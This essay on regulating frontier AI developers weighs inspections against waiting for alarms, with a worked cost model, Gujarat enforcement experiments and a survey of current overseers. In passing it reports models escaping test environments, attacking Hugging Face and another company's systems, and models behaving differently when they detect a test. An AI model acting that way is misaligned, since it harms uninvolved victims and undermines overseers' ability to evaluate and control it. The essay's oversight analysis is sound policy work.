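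Outside monitoring is more limited after a model's release. A government can retest a public model at any time, and the institute has done so to build a baseline for judging newer systems. Ideally, it would also retest whenever a developer adds a tool such as web search or outsiders find a new way to improve a model's performance. But these tests show only how a model responds to officials, while the developer holds the records of how it responds to everyone else.

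Charnock and colleagues describe examining those records by having AI models grade large numbers of conversations and people read a small sample. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day and the models flag one in 10,000. People would then have 1,000 to check each day, and a team that can read only 50 would miss 95% of them. The team would also need rules to protect users' privacy. The subjects OpenAI has announced for its four assessors do not include the public's use of its released models.

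Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a good result cannot rule out bad behaviour in ordinary use.

Testing has also caused harm, as in the Hugging Face attack and the breaches by Anthropic's models. Reports in August 2026 described a similar case at Meta, where a misconfigured test let a model get online and compromise another company's systems. The victims had not agreed to take part in the tests and gained nothing from them.

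A government that tests for hacking ability faces the same danger. A realistic test gives the model tools and something to attack. The test is most informative when the model's safeguards are switched off, and the British institute asks for models in that state. The institute acknowledged that its work might produce systems more dangerous than those it received. It brings in specialists to attack its computers and find weaknesses, and it gives staff only the information they need.

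Those precautions protect the institute's secrets, but someone also has to watch what the model does during a test. OpenAI had systems that scanned its agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. It has since extended its monitoring to tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

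## Choosing the mix and knowing when to change it

An agency cannot test every system at every developer, so it has to decide where to inspect and where to rely on alarms and written duties. The choice depends mainly on how much damage happens before an alarm and whether inspectors would recognise a fault.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are imaginary and only illustrate the choice. An agency oversees one developer for a year and counts costs and harm in millions of pounds:

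- *p* = 0.1 is the chance that the developer's system has a serious fault.
- *H* = 100 is the harm the fault would do if nobody intervened.
- *a* = 0.8 is the chance that somebody raises an alarm, after which the agency prevents any further harm.
- *s* = 0.3 is the share of the harm done before the alarm.

If the agency waits, the harm it should expect is:

*L* = *pH*(*as* + 1 − *a*)

The expression in brackets is the average share of the harm that occurs. It comes to 0.24 for the cases with an alarm plus 0.2 for the cases without one, or 0.44, so *L* is 4.4. (In the earlier inequality, *L* did not include the chance of a fault. Here it does.)

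An inspection costs *c* = 0.8 and finds the fault in time with probability *d*. It is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents, *dL*, is greater than *c*, which requires *d* to be above about 0.18. The agency should therefore inspect if it has skilled inspectors with *d* = 0.5, who prevent 2.2 of expected harm, but wait if its inspectors are unskilled, with *d* = 0.1, because they prevent only 0.44.

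The result changes if all the harm happens before any alarm, as when a thief publishes a dangerous model's weights. Then *s* is 1, *L* rises to 10, and even unskilled inspectors prevent 1.0, more than they cost. But if the agency trusts the company and halves its estimate of *p*, it expects inspectors to prevent only 0.5, so it waits. *L* is also 10 if nobody outside the company can raise an alarm, because then *a* is zero, and this is nearly the case with internal deployment.

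Written duties affect the choice by changing these numbers. Suppose a reporting law raised the chance of an alarm from 0.8 to 0.95. With *s* at 0.3, *L* would fall from 4.4 to 3.35, a bigger reduction than unskilled inspectors could achieve. With *s* at 1, the same law would prevent nothing, because every report would arrive after the damage. An agency that can afford only one of the two should therefore choose reporting if it can interrupt the harm, and inspection otherwise.

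The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by an international group of researchers and companies, recommends a similar division. It prioritizes prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly, and recommends sustained monitoring for harms that build up slowly. Where the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for testing developers' models before deployment against thresholds set in advance.

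*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) points out that an agency can also set a duty for one stage and check compliance at another. Suppose a law limits how much risk a bank's lending model may take. The agency could test the model before the bank uses it, or examine it only after heavy losses. Waiting avoids the cost of many audits that would find nothing, while testing early can prevent the losses. Either way, the agency judges the model itself. If it judged only the losses, it might punish the bank for losses caused by a recession.

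Their framework fits frontier developers less well. It assumes that the regulator can inspect an algorithm after the firm trains it and before the firm deploys it. The attack on Hugging Face happened before that point. The framework also assumes that the regulator and the firm both know how the training data relate to later conditions, but for a new frontier model, perhaps neither does.

### The value of learning by inspecting

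The worked example covers only one year. Suppose a first inspection teaches the agency enough to raise *d* from 0.1 to 0.5 the next year, when a new system poses the same risks. The table shows the agency's gain from inspecting in both years, after paying for the inspections.

| Situation | *L* | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm after 30% of the harm, *p* = 0.1 | 4.4 | −0.36 | 1.40 | 1.04 |
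| Alarm after 30% of the harm, *p* = 0.05 | 2.2 | −0.58 | 0.30 | −0.28 |
| Alarm after all the harm, *p* = 0.1 | 10 | 0.20 | 4.20 | 4.40 |
| Alarm after all the harm, *p* = 0.05 | 5 | −0.30 | 1.70 | 1.40 |

In the first row, an agency that looks one year ahead sees a loss of 0.36 and waits. A year later *d* is still 0.1, so it waits again. It could stay ignorant indefinitely this way, although each decision looks sensible on its own.

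In the rows with *p* = 0.05, the agency trusts the company. If alarms come early, waiting is the right choice even when the results are counted over two years. If alarms come too late, inspecting loses money in the first year but gains 1.4 over both years, so the agency should inspect even though it trusts the company.

These gains depend on how much the agency remembers. In the first row, the first inspection is worthwhile only if it raises *d* to at least about 0.26. An agency could fall short of that level if its two best inspectors left for better-paid jobs, or if the developer's next system worked very differently.

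Regular testing also gives an agency a baseline. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) simulates gaps in a programme of tests for dangerous capabilities. With these gaps, testers' estimates of the danger became more biased, and they took longer to notice that an AI model had crossed a threshold. The simulation is theoretical, so it can't show how large either problem would be in practice.

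American tax officials face a similar trade-off. When they audit people whose returns look suspicious, they recover more money but learn little about evasion by everyone else. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) used anonymised Internal Revenue Service records to compare ways of choosing whom to audit. Methods designed only to maximise revenue gave biased estimates of the population's total unpaid tax. Even a few random audits greatly reduced the bias. But random audits also burden people who have paid what they owe, so the study favours combining both kinds in one programme and keeping the random share small.

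### An experiment with extra inspections

Random inspections may give an agency information but do little to change firms' behaviour. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested this with an environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where some of them also ran the audit experiment.

J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary of the trial, describes how researchers randomly chose 481 highly polluting plants for extra inspections and left 479 under the usual system. Each chosen plant got one guaranteed visit and then had a 66% chance of another every quarter. The regulator had no say in which of these plants got the extra visits.

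The chosen plants received about twice as many inspections as before, but their compliance improved only slightly. Most of the improvement came from plants that would otherwise have been just above the legal limit, according to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*. Inspectors also found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the visits the regulator had chosen itself.

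To explain this, Duflo and colleagues built a model of how the regulator picks its targets and used the experiment to estimate it. Half the plants received fewer than one discretionary inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to pollute most might receive ten. In simulations, targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment provides solid evidence that doubling inspections had a small effect, but the factor of three is less certain because it depends on the model.

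The regulator targeted well despite knowing little about how much each plant polluted, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. But information alone may not be enough. IGC's *Building environmental regulation that enables growth* describes another Gujarat trial, in which researchers randomly chose which of about 350 plants around Surat would install devices that measured emissions continuously. The devices had no effect on emissions in the short term.

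An AI regulator could visit every frontier developer each year, since there are far fewer of them than there are factories in Gujarat. Its difficulty is choosing what to examine at each company, and it doesn't yet have the kind of experience that Gujarat's officials used to identify dirty plants.

Random checks of a developer's records would rarely find the most serious problems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and at first found three incidents. If each incident had filled one transcript, an inspector who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them.

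An agency should therefore spend most of its inspection time where it suspects trouble, and a small part on random checks to find problems it didn't suspect. Suppose software marks some of a company's transcripts as suspicious. If inspectors also read 200 randomly chosen unmarked transcripts and find two serious problems, the software is probably missing many more.

### What overseers do in practice

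The theories described earlier differ on what an agency will do when it trusts a firm and knows less than the firm does. The table classifies what the main overseers had done by early December 2026 and compares it with the prediction that such an agency will mostly wait for alarms.

| Overseer | What it does | Kind of monitoring | Does it fit the waiting prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Requests missing documents; questions developers after incidents; prepares its own tests | Rule-based and reactive, with proactive work in preparation | Partly |
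| UK AISI | Tests models that developers share | Proactive | No |
| US center (formerly CAISI) | Tests models that developers share, on a small budget | Proactive | Hard to tell, because it has no power to compel |
| California | Receives incident reports; investigated and sued OpenAI after an attack | Reactive | Yes, but it has no right to test models |
| New York | Will register developers and receive reports from January 2027 | Rule-based and reactive, as planned | Too early to tell |
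| US Federal Trade Commission | Investigates several developers | Unclear, because nobody has said publicly what prompted it | Hard to tell |

The AI Office is the most informative case because it has the legal power to search. Its early choices fit the waiting prediction fairly well. It asked for missing documents, which takes little expertise, and it questioned developers about safety after their systems had caused trouble. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, links those questions to incidents in which models escaped their test environments. The Commission has also set up confidential tools for complaints and whistleblowing, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

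The Commission also responded to an alarm under an older law. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into X's Grok tool after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

But the Office is also preparing to gather its own evidence. Etailment reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models without relying only on developers' statements. The European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks expert advice on embedded evaluations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory forum. An agency content to wait would have little reason to take these steps, so the theory that agencies invest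 in expertise explains them better.

The Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so the lack of model tests so far may only mean that it isn't ready. The evidence will be clearer once its test environments work. If the Office then examines models that nobody has complained about, the waiting prediction will have failed for the agency best placed to test it. If it uses the environments only after incidents, the prediction will look much stronger.

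Britain's institute is the clearest exception, since it began testing well before the incidents of 2026. But the government created it to test models, so it could not choose freely among the three kinds of monitoring. Its early start is therefore better evidence of what ministers wanted than of how a regulator divides its time. Its close work with developers also fits stewardship theory, and its focus on dangers that need government expertise fits hybrid governance.

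The American center has a similar role but much less money. It concentrates its evaluations on cyber, biological and chemical risks (Mehta 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*). California's attorney general has no right to test models, so he would have had to wait for an alarm whatever he thought of OpenAI's goals.

The waiting prediction also assumes that a country has a working system for reporting incidents, and most countries don't. The World Internet Conference report used public information to assess 24 countries as of 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. An agency in one of the other countries would have to rely on the press or on victims who knew whom to contact.

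*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says current oversight is mainly retrospective and relies on information from the regulated firm. It warns that such oversight can become a formality, and proposes that regulators observe AI systems while they operate, mostly with automated tools. Officials would still need to understand what those tools reported.

### Triggers for closer monitoring

The FAA left most of the search for safety problems to Boeing until a crash. An agency can guard against the same delay by deciding in advance what will trigger a closer look. EU law already has one such trigger. According to Mondaq, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if a company's answers are insufficient. But the Office doesn't have to, and it decides what counts as insufficient.

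Each number in the worked example suggests triggers:

- **A fault has become more likely.** The company has weakened a safety commitment, come under new commercial pressure or failed to explain a strange event.
- **Alarms have become less likely or will come later.** The company now keeps its best system for internal use, or has stopped keeping certain logs.
- **The possible harm has grown.** A test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold.
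- **The agency has become better at finding faults.** It has hired specialists or gained deeper access, so inspections that were not worthwhile last year may be worthwhile now.

Triggers for inspection have to work before anyone fully understands the problem. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The traffic would not have set off a trigger that required proof of harm. A trigger that covered every unexplained external connection could have brought inspectors in two months earlier, but they would also have had to investigate many harmless errors.

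*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes escalating after a single serious incident but not after many mild ones. This saves effort, but someone has to judge early how serious an incident is, and in May the traffic apparently looked minor.

The speed of development can also trigger a change in the mix. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long they take to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If a company replaces its internal model every three weeks and a proper review takes six, reviewers will report on models the company no longer uses. The agency could then demand a longer gap between versions or put inspectors in the company permanently.

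Mehta borrows from banking, where regulators make banks hold more capital as their risks grow. He would tighten a developer's safeguards when recent measurements pointed to more risk, and do so at once if a model crossed a danger threshold announced in advance. One measurement is the number of hours experts have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access. He would require stronger safeguards when this total is low, because the risks of a little-tested model are more uncertain. With his provisional weights, and equally independent testers, 1,000 hours through an ordinary interface count as 200, while 250 hours with full access to the model's internals count as 250. A company would therefore need many more hours of shallow testing to make up for poor access.

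Another of his measurements multiplies the computing power used in training by scores for a model's autonomy and its reach into other systems, and here a high result calls for stronger safeguards. A powerful model in a sealed test environment would have almost no reach, so its result would be close to zero. That would be dangerously reassuring, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in such an environment but still reached Hugging Face. Mehta therefore includes a minimum score for reach for very capable models. In these cases the result depends mostly on that minimum, and he doesn't say how high it should be.

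An agency also needs to know when it can monitor a company less, and a clean inspection can be weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose again that the chance of a fault is 10%. If inspectors find nothing, that chance falls to about 5% when *d* = 0.5, but only to about 9% when *d* = 0.1. An inexperienced agency therefore has little reason to move its staff elsewhere after one clean inspection.

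Fixed triggers have a drawback, because the Gujarat regulator's judgement was valuable. An agency that acts only on a list made in advance will ignore an experienced inspector's hunch, and a company that knows the list can stop just short of setting off a trigger. But a purely discretionary agency can always find a reason to put off a confrontation. Mehta suggests a compromise from banking called "guided discretion", in which the agency publishes a standard indicator and must discuss it publicly, but keeps the final decision. If officials had to explain why they did not inspect after a trigger, they would find it harder to skip an inspection for convenience.

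### Capture and dependence on the company

An agency may fail to respond to a trigger because it has come to serve the industry it oversees, which political scientists call capture. It may also fail because it depends on the company for facts, skills or money, even if every official is honest.

An agency can be lenient without having been captured. *Rule versus Discretion* (Montagnes and Wolton, 2017) models a company that must decide whether to enter a new market before anyone knows how much harm its product will do. The company may stay out if it fears strict regulation later. Legislators who want the investment can reassure it by fixing a rule in advance or by delegating regulation to an official who cares more about profits than they do. When the company doesn't know whether it will be regulated, legislators may do best with the pro-business official, since he can still adapt to what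 he learns.

Politicians may therefore have chosen a lenient AI regulator on purpose, and replacing its staff would not change what the politicians wanted. But in the model, everyone learns how harmful the product is once the company has invested. With frontier AI, the harm may stay unclear for years, so legislators could keep accepting the harm that comes with leniency without knowing how large it is.

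The most immediate problem is that regulators depend on AI companies for information. Drug inspectors and tax officials can also demand confidential records, but they know what to ask for because they know what the law requires of a firm. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that governments don't yet know whether or how to regulate AI, so they lack this starting point. It adds that AI companies might manipulate the information they share, as financial firms have tended to game tests of whether they could survive a crisis.

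The main remedy is to have several sources of information that the company doesn't control. The Commission's whistleblower tool lets employees reveal that a system exists, and its planned test environments could show what the system does. The test environments would reduce the Commission's dependence on developers but not end it, because developers still have to supply the models.

An agency that lacks expertise may have to rely on people who work for developers or hope to. *The Watchtower Imperative* would require evaluators to be formally accredited and bar them from depending financially on the companies they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest a contractual cooling-off period for embedded evaluators, mainly to protect trade secrets. A delay before evaluators could join a company they had assessed would also make it harder for the company to reward a lenient report with a job. But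 it would make evaluators harder to recruit, because few people have the skills and developers pay much more than a public agency can.

Governments could instead license private regulators and pay them for good work, but the obvious method, paying only for violations caught, fails. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies see how much effort a private regulator makes before they decide how careful to be. If a regulator spends £1 million on better tests, the companies notice and behave well, so it catches no violations and loses the £1 million. Rivals that spend nothing avoid this loss, so over time the private regulators stop investing and the companies become careless again.

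Bova and colleagues recommend paying private regulators unless the government finds that they missed a violation they should have caught. This rewards them for deterring violations, but the government must be able to find the ones they miss. In Gujarat's audit experiment, independent engineers did this by repeating some of the auditors' readings. An AI agency would need its own testers to do the same, so it would still have to build expertise. In the paper's model, companies also choose their regulator, and in practice they might look for the least demanding one.

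Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a whole government may depend on AI companies for its own operations, and in some cases for investments and taxes. A minister whose department runs on a company's models will hesitate before ordering the company to switch them off. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent supervisor with the authority to stop a system. They also want proof that this authority works, either from actual use or from a test that outsiders have watched.

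They write that at most developers an outsider can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. The Commission can order a recall but had not ordered one from OpenAI or Anthropic by November 2026. Before it needs to order one, it could rehearse a recall with a developer to find out how long it would take.
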